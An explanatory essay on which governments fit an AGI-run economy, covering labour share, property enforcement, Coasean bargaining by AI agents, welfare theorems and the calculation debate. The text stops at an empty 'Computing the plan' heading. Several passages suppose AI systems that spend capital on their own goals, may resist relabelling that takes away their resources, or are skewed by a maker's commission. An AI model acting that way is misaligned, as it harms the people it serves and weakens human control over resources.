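# Which governments fit an economy run by advanced AI: the political assumptions inside economic models

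## What economic models leave unsaid about government

An economic model is a simplified description of an economy, usually a handful of equations, that economists use to work out what follows from a set of assumptions. The economist decides who is in the model (workers, firms, owners of machines), what each wants and how they trade, and then calculates wages, prices or growth. Economists now build such models for a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, including physical work through robots. These models usually specify who produces, owns and consumes, but seldom who enforces the ownership, who collects the taxes, or why the people in power would continue to keep the promises on which the results depend. Those are matters for political institutions, the rules and bodies that make, change and enforce collective decisions,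 such as courts, elections, tax offices and armies.

Every such model includes an allocation mechanism, the procedure that decides who gets which resources. Market prices, bargaining and a central plan are all examples. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, gives the example of two children sharing a pie, where one cuts and the other chooses. Since the chooser will take the bigger piece, the cutter has an incentive to cut evenly. The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared a Nobel prize for the theory of these procedures. His prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), defines a mechanism as the moves open to each participant and a rule that assigns a physical outcome to every combination of moves. Tastes and technology are not part of the mechanism. A legislature can change the moves and the rule, but it cannot directly change people's tastes.

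The pie example depends on an unmentioned adult to enforce the rule, because nothing in the rule itself stops the first child from taking the whole pie.

Economists call what a model explains "endogenous" and what it takes as given "exogenous". A model of the housing market may explain house prices while taking the interest rate as given. Economic models nearly always take property and government as given, and Hurwicz wondered whether economists could include institutions as unknowns instead of treating them "as fixed parts of the landscape". Treating them as fixed does little harm to a forecast of next year's house prices, because next year's courts will work much as this year's do, but it is a bigger problem when the change under study is large enough to alter the courts.

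### From a register to a police force

A homeowner's property right is a claim to use the house, sell it or keep others out, which some power will enforce. The visible part is an entry in a land register. If a stranger moves in and refuses to leave, the owner shows the entry to a judge, who orders the stranger out. If the stranger ignores the order, officers of the court come to remove him, and if he bars the door, the police break it down. Most owners never need more than the register entry, because everyone knows how the later steps would go. A share in a company that runs data centres rests on the same sequence, with more legal documents between the shareholder and the property.

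Hurwicz gave this chain a place in economic theory. He argued that a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only his own move, does not enforce itself, as some economists had concluded it did. The calculation covers only legal moves. People actually play a "true game" that also includes theft, fraud and refusal to pay, and a player with no better legal move may well have a better illegal one. Hurwicz defined enforcement as successful when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. An equation in which owners receive the return on their capital therefore assumes a working police force, even if the paper never uses the word "government".

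### Why labour matters twice

National income divides into a labour share, the fraction paid for work, and a capital share, the fraction paid to owners of productive assets such as machines and buildings. The conventional figure for the US labour share is 60 percent. An economy is fully automated when no important output still requires human labour.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, described the move towards that state as a change in the production function, the formula that relates inputs to output. For an industrial economy he wrote it as Y = A F(K, L), where output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L. Firms can multiply machines but not workers, so workers are the scarce input and wages rise. With AGI and capable robots the formula becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M counts machines that can do whatever a worker does. Because L and M are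 added together, a unit of either earns the same, and people receive L/(L + M) of what the two earn together. With 99 machine workers for every human one, that share is 1 percent, and it keeps falling as firms build more machines. Restrepo (2025) reached the same end point in a model where computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and although people may still earn something, labour's share of GDP converges to zero.

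Governments would also stop depending on workers for tax revenue. Korinek expects governments to have to shift their revenue from labour to capital, or to new forms of value-added tax, at the same time as the need for social spending grows. Workers can also stop output by going on strike. Soldiers and police officers are workers too, so a ruler who wants to turn on the population needs a good part of it to cooperate. AI that replaces labour weakens all of these forms of leverage. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* concludes that society would have less incentive to care about people, while those who already hold power would become more effective and harder to dislodge.

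### Kulveit's objection

In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that omissions of this sort make most economic modelling of a world after AGI irrelevant or misleading. Economists reduce an enormously complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few differential equations. In Kulveit's view, solving the equations impresses outsiders but is the easy part, and the conclusion depends on how the world was simplified. He argued that this simplification relies on assumptions that have held so dependably among humans that hardly anyone writes them down. An economist who works on AI agreed in the comments and added that the habit persists partly because reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and small changes to an accepted model are much easier to publish.

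Secure property is one of these assumptions. Kulveit notes that a property right is often a row in a database, worth what the state is able and willing to enforce. Another assumption is that people have fairly stable preferences of their own. He compares humans among far more capable AIs to a five-year-old among adults. The child has wishes, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes by pressure and often just by explaining what will happen next. The law gives children special protection partly for that reason. Humans among such AIs might need similar protection, and economists could then no longer assume that people are free adults who choose for themselves.

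Market models also assume that participants can be counted, but an operator can copy an AI system, split it or merge it with another. They assume that consumers are human, but an AI that owned capital and spent it on its own goals would also be a consumer. Finally, they separate labour, such as a farmhand who learns new tasks and cannot be owned, from capital, such as a tractor. An AI system may learn and make decisions as a farmhand does and still have an owner, who can make a thousand copies of it within a day.

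Some of these assumptions conflict. A common argument is that people will keep useful work because of comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse at everything can profitably do what they are least bad at, because the better worker's time is limited. But the economists who make this argument often treat AI as capital that firms can copy at will. The AI's time is then no longer limited in the way the argument requires, and the price of an hour of human work falls towards the cost of running another copy. The theory of comparative advantage is still true, but in Kulveit's example it is compatible with a wage one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum.

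Kulveit supposes that a forecast rests on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten hold is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. This figure is an illustration rather than a reliable estimate, because Kulveit picked 60 percent for the example and the multiplication treats the assumptions as independent. The true figure is higher if assumptions tend to hold together, as secure property and human consumers might, and lower if they conflict, as with comparative advantage. A conclusion that needs only three of the ten assumptions has about a 22 percent chance of holding by the same arithmetic.

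A sympathetic commenter asked which published conclusions fail once AIs consume, or once they influence what humans want. Explosive growth and a shrinking labour share seemed to him to hold in both cases. Kulveit answered with two works whose central assumptions he considered implicit and unlikely: Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which predicts small effects, and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which forecasts extreme inequality. His personal estimates of the odds that those assumptions are true were roughly one in a thousand for Acemoglu's and one in a hundred for Trammell's.

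The commenter is right about the labour share. The fraction L/(L + M) falls as machines multiply, regardless of who buys the output or what has shaped their tastes. But a falling labour share only shows that a smaller share of income will be paid as wages. The rest could go to private shareholders, a public fund, the AIs themselves or whoever has seized the data centres, and neither Korinek's formula nor Restrepo's limit determines which. Most of what a citizen would want to know about such an economy, starting with whether she will have an income, depends on who receives that money.

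Kulveit ends by asking economists to state their assumptions about whether AIs are agents, how they consume, whether they own capital, and what system of governance is compatible with the modelled economy. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the call for applications to a May 2026 meeting in Berkeley, takes up the last question, asking how political systems can adapt to a world where humans are no longer necessary and what the equilibrium would look like.

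### What one current model holds fixed

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, partly because it is open about what it leaves out. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. It models the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. In the model, people or capital perform each task. AI automates or assists a growing share of cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), displaced workers look for other jobs, and savers supply more capital when its return rises. The model assumes no rapid advance in robotics, so even its extreme scenario is far from full automation.

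| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the path without AI | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Labour share, percent of income (60 without AI) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Total labour income, percent above the path without AI | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Total capital income, percent above the path without AI | 3.1 | 18.9 | 81.4 |
| Unemployment, percent of all workers | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

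In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but total wages are almost exactly the same. Practically the whole gain goes to owners of capital, as the two income rows show. A government that relied on wage taxes would collect hardly more than it would have without AI, even in a year when GDP grew by 15 percent.

Government appears in the equations only as a lump-sum tax on households that funds research. The tax does not depend on anything households do, so it does not change their behaviour. The research budget rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. Because the budget is a share of GDP, households in the extreme scenario pay about a third more than they otherwise would, in a year when 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. The model does not allow for people evading the tax, voting it down or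 diverting the money to the unemployed. Korinek and colleagues list "political economy considerations" among the forces they omit, along with catastrophic risks, business cycles and financial disruption.

The supply of capital involves a less visible political assumption. In the extreme scenario, savers provide 56 percent more capital than they would without AI, which makes sense only if they expect to keep the proceeds. The paper does not study the fear of confiscation, but it includes a rerun in which capital responds a third as strongly to higher returns. That change moves the average wage from 9.7 percent above the path without AI to 9.2 percent below it. Investors who feared confiscation by a future government would not behave exactly like the savers in that rerun, but the result gives some sense of how much wages depend on their willingness to invest.

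Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together, would restore their income to what it would have been without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They note that transfers this large have no precedent as a response to technological change, and they leave the question of which institutions could bring about shared prosperity outside their framework. That omission is defensible over a four-year horizon, because American courts and tax offices in 2030 will probably resemble those of 2026, and people will still be doing most of the work. But in an economy that has no use for workers, a model that omits these institutions leaves out what determines who has an income.

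### The two-part test

Hurwicz insisted that a law such as Social Security can be carried out only if the legislation specifies who receives money, an agency checks who qualifies, and someone collects the funds. He wrote that "even the most attractive mechanism remains a utopia" where this is impossible or too expensive.

Ability alone is not enough, since officials who can collect 9 percent of GDP can also keep it. Hurwicz's lecture on this problem, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", takes its title from the Roman poet Juvenal. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, but Hurwicz thought real societies manage to end it. Some officials, whom he called intervenors, refuse corruption on principle and have the standing to restrain others. Guards can also watch one another in a circle. Where voting is free, citizens can act as the top-level guardians, because they have both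 a reason and the power to throw out supervisors who tolerate corruption. None of these methods works everywhere. Hurwicz's counterexample is Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which the authorities never effectively enforced.

A compatible government must meet two conditions in a model's economy. First, it can do what the model requires, such as enforcing property rights, collecting a tax or paying a transfer. Second, those able to change it have reason to keep it, given who receives the income and who controls the force in that economy. Promises tend to fail the second condition because of what economists call a commitment problem. A government may sincerely announce a permanent dividend, but if everyone can see that it will later have reason to stop paying, nobody can safely plan on the money.

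The 9 percent transfer shows that a government could meet one condition without meeting the other. The first requires a tax office that now collects much of its revenue from payrolls to tax capital income, which in the extreme scenario is 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The second requires owners, who take 55 percent of national income, and electricians and builders, who earn a third more than they would have without AI, to leave the tax in place. Otherwise, the displaced office workers would need enough votes to keep it.

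## Markets in which AI agents bargain at almost no cost

Governments set limits on factory smoke partly because the people who breathe it cannot easily strike a deal with the factory's owner. Ten thousand residents could in principle pay him to fit filters, or charge him for every tonne he emits, but they would first have to find one another, agree on a figure and collect the money, which could easily cost more than the filters.

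*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, examines what happens to markets when AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, can search, negotiate and pay at almost no cost. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks private bargains between agents could take over much of what regulators now do. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), he proposes that the state shrink to a "framework guarantor" that defines property, enforces contracts and prevents violence. Whether such a state could do its job, and whether it would last, depends on the assumptions in the theory behind the proposal.

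### The two welfare theorems

An allocation is Pareto efficient when no feasible change would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford, firms maximise profit, and supply equals demand in every market. By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The theorem needs several assumptions:

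- There is a market for everything people care about, and buyers know what they are buying.
- Nobody is big enough to influence prices.
- Nobody's actions affect anyone else except through prices.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

To prove this, suppose some other allocation made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than the one she bought, because otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something slightly better. The alternative therefore costs more in total than the equilibrium. But firms have already chosen the output with the highest value at equilibrium prices, so the economy cannot produce the alternative.

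The proof doesn't depend on how much Ann owns. An economy in which one man owns everything and the rest go hungry can be Pareto efficient, because feeding them would make him worse off.

Under the second welfare theorem, any Pareto efficient allocation, including a fairly equal one, can arise as a competitive equilibrium if people start with the right holdings. A government that dislikes the market's result should therefore redistribute what people start with and then let them trade. The theorem also requires, roughly, that people prefer mixtures to extremes and that production has no economies of scale. AI fits the condition on economies of scale badly. Shahidi and colleagues point out that training a large model has a high fixed cost, while the cost of operating agents varies mostly with use. A developer that charged only the cost of each extra query would never recover the cost of training,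 so it has to charge more, which a firm without influence over prices cannot do.

Neither theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. In 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved two versions of a theorem that does. The first assumes that everyone starts with some of every good. They regarded this as unrealistic, and the second assumes instead that everyone can supply some kind of labour that is useful in production. If automation makes a person's labour useless and she owns nothing else, neither version covers her.

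### Why governments cannot make true lump-sum transfers

A government needs lump-sum transfers to redistribute starting holdings without disturbing the market. Goldstein and Salib rely heavily on these transfers in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), arguing that markets combined with them can produce any distribution of wealth, so even a perfect AI planner could not find a better allocation. No government has ever been able to make such transfers in the form the theorem needs.

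A lump-sum tax on a surgeon must be the same whether she operates, takes up painting or does not work at all. To charge her more than a cleaner with lower earning potential, the tax office would have to know what she *could* earn, and she has every reason to hide that. If the office infers it from her salary, it is taxing her salary, and she may operate less. Charging every adult the same amount avoids this problem but takes no more from the surgeon than from the cleaner. The British government came close to such a flat charge in 1990 with the Community Charge, known as the poll tax. Millions of people did not pay, a protest in London turned into a riot, and Parliament replaced the tax in 1993.

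AI would change the problem without removing it. Once nobody earns wages, the tax office no longer needs to know how talented people are, and an equal grant to every citizen is a true lump sum for the people who receive it. But somebody has to pay for the grant, and the owners of data centres and robots can respond to a tax by saving less or moving their assets abroad. A surprise levy on what they already own would not change their behaviour if they believed it would never happen again. They would have little reason to believe that, because the government could always impose another levy, and better data would not solve this commitment problem.

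Better data also worsens another problem, because a tax office that knew exactly how much each person could pay could take all of it. Nothing in the second theorem gives the office a reason to pass the money on to the cleaner.

### Coase and the noisy factory

The first theorem fails when one person's activity harms another and no price covers the harm. Economists call this an externality, and their usual remedy was to tax whoever caused it. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase objected that the harm runs in both directions. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, letting them roam hurts the farmer and penning them in hurts the rancher, so the question is which harm is worth avoiding. Essential Scholars (2023) describes one of the English court cases Coase used, Sturges v. Bridgman (1879), in which a doctor won against a London confectioner whose heavy machinery disturbed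 him next door. Coase observed that if the machines earned the confectioner more than quiet was worth to the doctor, the confectioner could still have paid the doctor to put up with the noise.

According to the Coase theorem, if rights are clear, courts enforce them and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start.

Suppose a factory gains 100 from a noisy machine, and the noise costs a neighbour 60. If the factory has the right to make noise, the neighbour would pay at most 60 to stop it and the factory would want at least 100, so the machine keeps running. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the factory can offer her anything between 60 and 100, say 80, and she accepts. The machine runs in both cases, but the neighbour loses 60 in the first and gains 20 in the second.

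Now suppose the noise does 150 of harm and the neighbour has only 40. If she has the right to quiet, the factory cannot offer enough to change her mind, and the machine stops. If the factory has the right to make noise, she would need to offer at least 100, which she doesn't have, so the machine runs even though it does more harm than good.

| Harm to neighbour | Who holds the right | Does the noise continue? | Payment | Factory's gain | Neighbour's gain |
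|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Factory | Yes | None | 100 | −60 |
| 60 | Neighbour | Yes | Factory pays 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 150 (neighbour owns 40) | Factory | Yes | None | 100 | −150 |
| 150 (neighbour owns 40) | Neighbour | No | None | 0 | 0 |

Bargaining is already free in all four rows, so AI agents would not change any of them. An economist would call even the third row Pareto efficient, because the neighbour has only 40 to offer, which is too little to make quiet worthwhile for the factory. The more popular reading of Coase, that the outcome is the same whoever holds the right, does not hold here.

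Today, if the neighbour has a job, she could borrow the missing 60 against her future wages and buy the quiet, which costs 100 and is worth 150 to her. If there were no demand for her work, she would have no future wages to borrow against. Full automation would therefore put many more people in the third row.

Krier sees the problem and writes that the first allocation of rights is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". His example is a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash now. Krier would start from the rights that centuries of court decisions have established and let democratic politics amend them. He also proposes vouchers so that the poor can afford a good agent. A voucher would get the neighbour a skilled negotiator, but it would not add to the 40 she can offer. His other suggestion, a basic allocation of computing credits that people could spend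 as they like, might, but somebody would have to fund that transfer.

### What the agents would do

Transaction costs are the costs of using a market: learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side performs. In their slides for *The Coasean Singularity?*, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) argue that many transaction costs are labour costs, and that AI lowers those costs, perhaps radically. They also state their assumption that people will still have wants and will use markets to satisfy some of them. A person without an income could not use markets to satisfy those wants.

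For people who do have money, the gains could be large. Running an agent requires only computing power, so it can negotiate with many landlords at once and start in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. It can read a phone contract that its owner would have misjudged. Agents could also make better market designs practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method requires each side to rank its options, and few people have the patience to rank a thousand jobs. An agent that knows its owner's tastes could do so quickly.

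Shahidi and colleagues call the total effect an empirical question. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers converge on a single price, but it largely did not. Firms may respond to clever agents by making prices more confusing. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right person.

Krier goes further. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for diesel fumes on their street, and the truck either pays or goes another way. If a neighbour is in labour, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road for her. In another example, a factory wants to emit more, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a collective price. The coalition would help people who are now too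 scattered to organise, but it would also be large enough to set its own price, and the first welfare theorem assumes that no seller can do that. Coase's theorem and the welfare theorems describe different kinds of market, so evidence that an economy fits one does not show that it fits the other.

The harder problem is that people can lie about what they would accept. If a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, for example, each homeowner has an incentive to hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes a voluntary club in which every owner privately enters the lowest price he would accept. Software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price, so nobody gains by exaggerating.

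Even when AI agents bargain at almost no cost, an owner can gain by overstating the price he would accept. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, all three must agree, and each is paid the highest asking price, which is 30. The first two cannot raise that price by adding a little to their figures, but the third can. If the developer would pay up to 40 each, the third owner gains 10 by entering 40, but if he guesses too high he prevents a deal that would have suited everyone. A faster computer does not help, because the missing information is known only to other people, who profit from hiding it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every worthwhile trade. *Coordination challenges for preventing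 AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises a similar concern that AI systems could serve their owners faithfully and still fail, catastrophically, to reach a bargain.

Krier adds two safeguards against owners who hold out. An owner who claims that his house is worth 10 million would pay tax on 10 million, and any coalition that vetoes a project would have to compensate everyone whom the veto harms. Both might work, but neither is voluntary. The first needs a tax office, and the second changes who holds the right, because an owner who must pay for refusing no longer has a full right to refuse. Someone with authority over the homeowners has to impose that change.

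In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) start from a related problem, that corrective taxes require precise knowledge of the harm and Coasean deals require frictionless bargaining. They propose payments based on how far each participant's action departs from the market average and on an outcome that everyone can observe. Participants would not have to reveal their private information, but someone would still have to run the scheme and make those who owe money pay.

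### When the AIs count as consumers

Both welfare theorems assume a clean division between people, whose wellbeing counts, and things. Elija Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (April 2026) restates the first theorem without this assumption and gives every AI one of four labels. A tool has no wellbeing. A delegate chooses on behalf of someone else and does not count in its own right. An "agent", in Perrier's narrower sense, counts because it makes its own economic decisions, and a welfare subject counts because it may be conscious or able to suffer. Humans always count. Perrier does not claim that any present AI is an agent in this sense or a welfare subject.

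The model also extends the standard theory, in which a person's welfare is a function of what she consumes. Perrier writes welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is consumption, r is a list of rights that affect her autonomy, and s is the "institutional state", meaning the rules on delegation, manipulation, verification and liability. Two people with the same income can then differ in welfare if one chose freely and a persuasive machine steered the other.

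The theorem has seven conditions:

1. Someone settles every AI's label before trading begins, or fixes a procedure for doing so.
2. Every right that matters to welfare has a price, an assigned holder or the protection of the state.
3. Each delegate wants what its principal wants, or faces a charge that brings its choices into line.
4. Nobody can manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without either paying for it or answering to rules.
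5. Every exchange comes with reliable terms on origin, quality, liability and alignment.
6. Nobody influences prices, and everyone who counts picks the best bundle they can afford.
7. Everyone who counts would always like a little more of something that has a price.

If all seven conditions hold, the equilibrium is efficient, and the proof is the same as in the Ann example, but with more goods. The first five conditions require a lot of government, because somebody must decide which machines count, write the rules on manipulation, and hold sellers responsible for what they sell.

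On the third condition, Perrier gives a bound on the owner's loss. If a delegate's estimate of her welfare is never wrong by more than some amount, she loses at most twice that amount when it chooses for her. Suppose a flat by the park is worth 100 to her and a flat by the station 91. An agent that undervalues the first by 5 and overvalues the second by 5 will score them at 95 and 96 and rent the station flat. She loses 9, within the limit of 10. The bound is reassuring when an agent's errors are small, but it doesn't help with an agent whose maker takes a commission from the station landlord unless somebody can find out how large the distortion is.

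The first condition matters most if AIs become consumers. Suppose an economy has ten units of electricity, and people use six while AI systems use four on projects of their own that no human values. If the AIs are tools, this is wasteful, and giving their four units to people would be an improvement. If the AIs count as consumers, that change would make them worse off, so the original division is efficient. A division that gives the AIs all ten units is also efficient, and the theorem would hold in that economy even though people could freeze.

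In standard theory, a government could then remedy this by giving people more to start with, as in the second welfare theorem. Perrier leaves a version of that theorem for economies of this kind to future work. He also compares allocations only under the same institutions. That is reasonable for a proof, but his theorem cannot show whether the people or AIs who gain under those institutions would keep those institutions, or whether AIs with most of the electricity would accept a label that took it away.

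### Cheap deals and cheap fraud

Goldstein and Salib expect falling transaction costs to strengthen markets, because AI may make it cheaper to verify quality, detect fraud, monitor compliance and commit to contracts. But AI also makes it cheaper to forge documents, invent customers and write thousands of convincing fake reviews. The cost of checking whether the other party is honest is also a transaction cost, so it has to be counted along with the costs of searching and bargaining. If an agent saves a buyer $5 in search costs on a $100 purchase, but her chance of losing the whole payment to fraud rises by more than five percentage points, she is worse off on average.

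Nobody in this debate has measured that sum. Shahidi and colleagues say fraud is already a major concern in online trade, citing fake listings and disputed card payments, but they don't estimate how much agents would add. Goldstein and Salib say detection might become cheaper.

Perrier's example of a "verification bottleneck" shows how the loss could spread from the victims to the whole market. Buyers see a certificate that should distinguish genuine goods from fakes. Once AI can produce convincing certificates for both, all the goods sell at one price. Suppose a genuine article is worth 100 to buyers and costs 70 to make, and a fake is worth nothing. If one in ten is fake, buyers will pay up to 90, and honest sellers stay. If four in ten are fake, buyers will pay at most 60, so honest sellers leave and only the fakes remain. Searching more offers does not help, because an agent that compares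 a million of them still cannot tell which goods are genuine.

AI probably lowers bargaining costs where claims can be checked against a trustworthy record, such as a bank balance, a delivery log or a land register. It is more likely to raise them where the only record is what strangers claim about themselves. Krier's proposals rely unusually heavily on such claims. If truck operators pay every household that reports a child with asthma, households have a reason to report one, and swindlers have a reason to invent households. Krier suggests holding payments in escrow and keeping reputation scores. Escrow guarantees payment without verifying that the child exists, and a reputation score does little to prevent fraud if its owner can discard a bad one and start again under a new name.

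Shahidi and colleagues discuss two defences. A platform can admit only registered users, although a banned user can open another account. A society can also build a system that proves each participant is a distinct human being. The World Foundation does this by scanning irises, and European governments are developing digital identity documents. The second defence works well only if it covers almost everyone. States are the obvious candidates to run it because they already keep registers of births and deaths and can make enrolment compulsory.

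Where states do not set the rules for these markets, private platforms will, and they have their own interests. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on Shahidi and colleagues, David Rothschild argues that platforms can restrict how agents talk to one another to keep it hard to leave, and would then keep a disproportionate share of the gains. He notes that people accept closed platforms because they are safer. Fraud therefore strengthens the platforms' position. An unelected company that decides who may trade, on what terms and with what right of appeal already does some of the work of a government.

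Some of the remedies also restore the transaction costs that the agents were supposed to remove. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for posting or to limit listings, because recipients learn nothing from a message that is free to send. A commenter on Krier's essay objected that certain frictions are useful for this reason, since a person who takes the trouble to apply for one job probably wants it. Transaction costs may still fall a long way, but there are reasons to keep them above zero in a market that includes strangers.

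### Contracts with the people who enforce contracts

Krier accepts that his system needs a state. If a trucking company agrees to a clean-air fee and then refuses to pay, a court must make it pay. He would also have the state ban some acts, such as releasing a pathogen, because no payment could compensate for the harm. This state may be smaller than today's, but it must be strong enough to overrule the richest company in the market, which raises the question of who could overrule the state.

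Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2002) explains why bargaining alone does not lead governments to efficient policies. If Coase's logic applied to politics, rulers and subjects would agree on efficient policies and divide the gains. A dictator whose monopolies impoverish the country could give them up for a generous pension. But once he has surrendered power, the new government can stop paying the pension, and if he stays in power, he can bring back the monopolies. No outside body can hold either side to the deal, and lower bargaining costs do not solve this commitment problem. The experiment reported in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the argument on a small scale. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves, even if some had more than others. However, an experimenter can enforce whatever promises the rules allow, and a sovereign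 state has no equivalent enforcer.

Krier calls this "a tricky challenge" and gives two answers. Openly recorded prices make theft and bribery more visible, and AI can audit spending and watch regulators for signs of capture. Both would help more in a country whose courts and voters can already punish officials than in one where officials have nothing to fear from exposure. Krier also expects the state to become gradually automated. An automated auditor is hard to bribe, but whoever controls its instructions can switch it off. Hurwicz's guards, who restrain one another, were people with consciences and careers of their own, whereas an automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order.

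Easier bargaining could even make politics worse. The economist Randall Holcombe applies Coase's theorem to government and finds that a small elite can bargain among themselves over policy because their transaction costs are low, while the masses face high costs and stay outside. Krier's agents might let everyone bargain, since 10,000 residents could organise as easily as ten executives. But people in a negotiation need something to offer. Workers can offer or withhold their work, and citizens their votes. If the work is no longer worth anything and only money counts in the bargaining, the masses could all have excellent agents and still gain nothing.

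In the fourth row of the noisy factory table, the neighbour holds the right to quiet and the machine stands idle. A law giving the factory the right to make noise would be worth 100 to its owner, so he would spend up to 100 lobbying for it. The neighbour would lose 150, but she can spend only 40 to resist. If their agents could bargain freely over legislation as well as noise, the factory would get the right. Krier would instead settle such basic questions by giving every resident one vote, regardless of wealth. That would protect the neighbour as long as the factory's owner cannot buy or ignore the result, which no bargain between their agents can guarantee.

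## An AI system that plans the whole economy

Krier's agents would decide what an economy produces through millions of private bargains. A central planner would instead tell every mine, factory and warehouse what to produce and where to send it. From 1920 until the 1940s, economists argued over whether anyone could do this well, in what they now call the socialist calculation debate. Around 1945 many of them thought the defenders of planning had won, but after the Soviet collapse most thought the critics had. The critics relied partly on the limits of human planners, so their arguments need to be reexamined if an AI system does the planning.

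### Mises and the coal mine

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owns all the land, machines and raw materials but lets people swap the consumer goods it gives them. If people regularly exchange one cigar for five cigarettes, the planners learn what a cigar is worth in cigarettes. But only the state can own a steel mill, so nobody buys or sells one, and steel mills have no price.

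Mises thought this would leave planners unable to choose between methods of production. They might know that they prefer 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but not whether to get electricity by damming a river or by extending a coal mine. The dam takes concrete and the mine takes machinery, and both have other uses. A private firm adds up the costs in money, at prices that reflect what other firms would pay for the same concrete. A planner with only a list of quantities has no common unit for comparing tonnes of concrete with hours of digging.

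Mises took the planners' aims as given. He wrote that the way the planning body would represent the will of the community was "of subsidiary importance" to his question.

### Lange's trial and error

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone had described a socialist economy as a system of equations with prices among the unknowns. He doubted that anyone could solve them in practice. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find the prices by trial and error. Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, describes the procedure, which Lange developed alongside Abba Lerner:

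1. Households choose their jobs and spend their income as they like.
2. A Central Planning Board announces a set of prices.
3. The managers of state-owned firms take these prices as given and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
4. The board compares what firms and households want to buy with what firms offer.
5. If there is a shortage of something, the board raises its price. If there is a surplus, it lowers the price. Everyone then adjusts, and the board looks again.

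Suppose the board first sets the price of steel at 30 a tonne. Factories order 140 tonnes, but the mills find it worthwhile to make only 60. The board raises the price to 60, and factories order 80 tonnes while the mills offer 120. When it lowers the price to 50, factories order 100 tonnes, the mills offer 100, and the board stops. It has found the price that balances supply and demand without knowing how a steel mill works or why anyone wanted the steel.

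In Lange's scheme, the board also decides how much the country invests. According to the economist Jacek Kochanowicz, who wrote the introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Lange preferred his scheme to an ordinary market for two reasons. Incomes would be more equal because nobody would live off capital, and long-term investment would not follow every swing in business opinion.

### Hayek on what planners cannot know

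Friedrich Hayek replied that the board would never have the facts it needed. Much of what matters in an economy is knowledge of a particular time and place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, recall examples from his 1945 essay, such as the shipper who knows which ships will sail half empty and the trader who knows of surplus stock. By the time such facts reach the board, they may no longer be true. People also have tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot put into words.

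In a 1968 lecture, Hayek went further and described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody knows yet. On this stronger view, as Goldstein and Salib explain it, people produce the information by making choices at real prices. A person may have no figure in mind for what she would pay to live ten minutes closer to work until she views two flats and has to pay the rent on one of them.

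Lange's board avoids part of this objection, because households and managers make their own choices at the prices it sets. But it cannot adjust the price of a product that nobody has thought of. Hayek also asked what would stop managers from cheating. To check that a manager had picked the cheapest method, inspectors would have to work out the cost of every method he had rejected.

A planner therefore has to elicit the facts, compute a good plan from them, and motivate people to report honestly and carry out the plan. Progress on one of these tasks may not help with the others. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of auctions, where the information is scattered among the bidders but one auctioneer does the computing. Giving the auctioneer a faster computer would not reveal what the bidders are willing to pay.

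### Computing the plan

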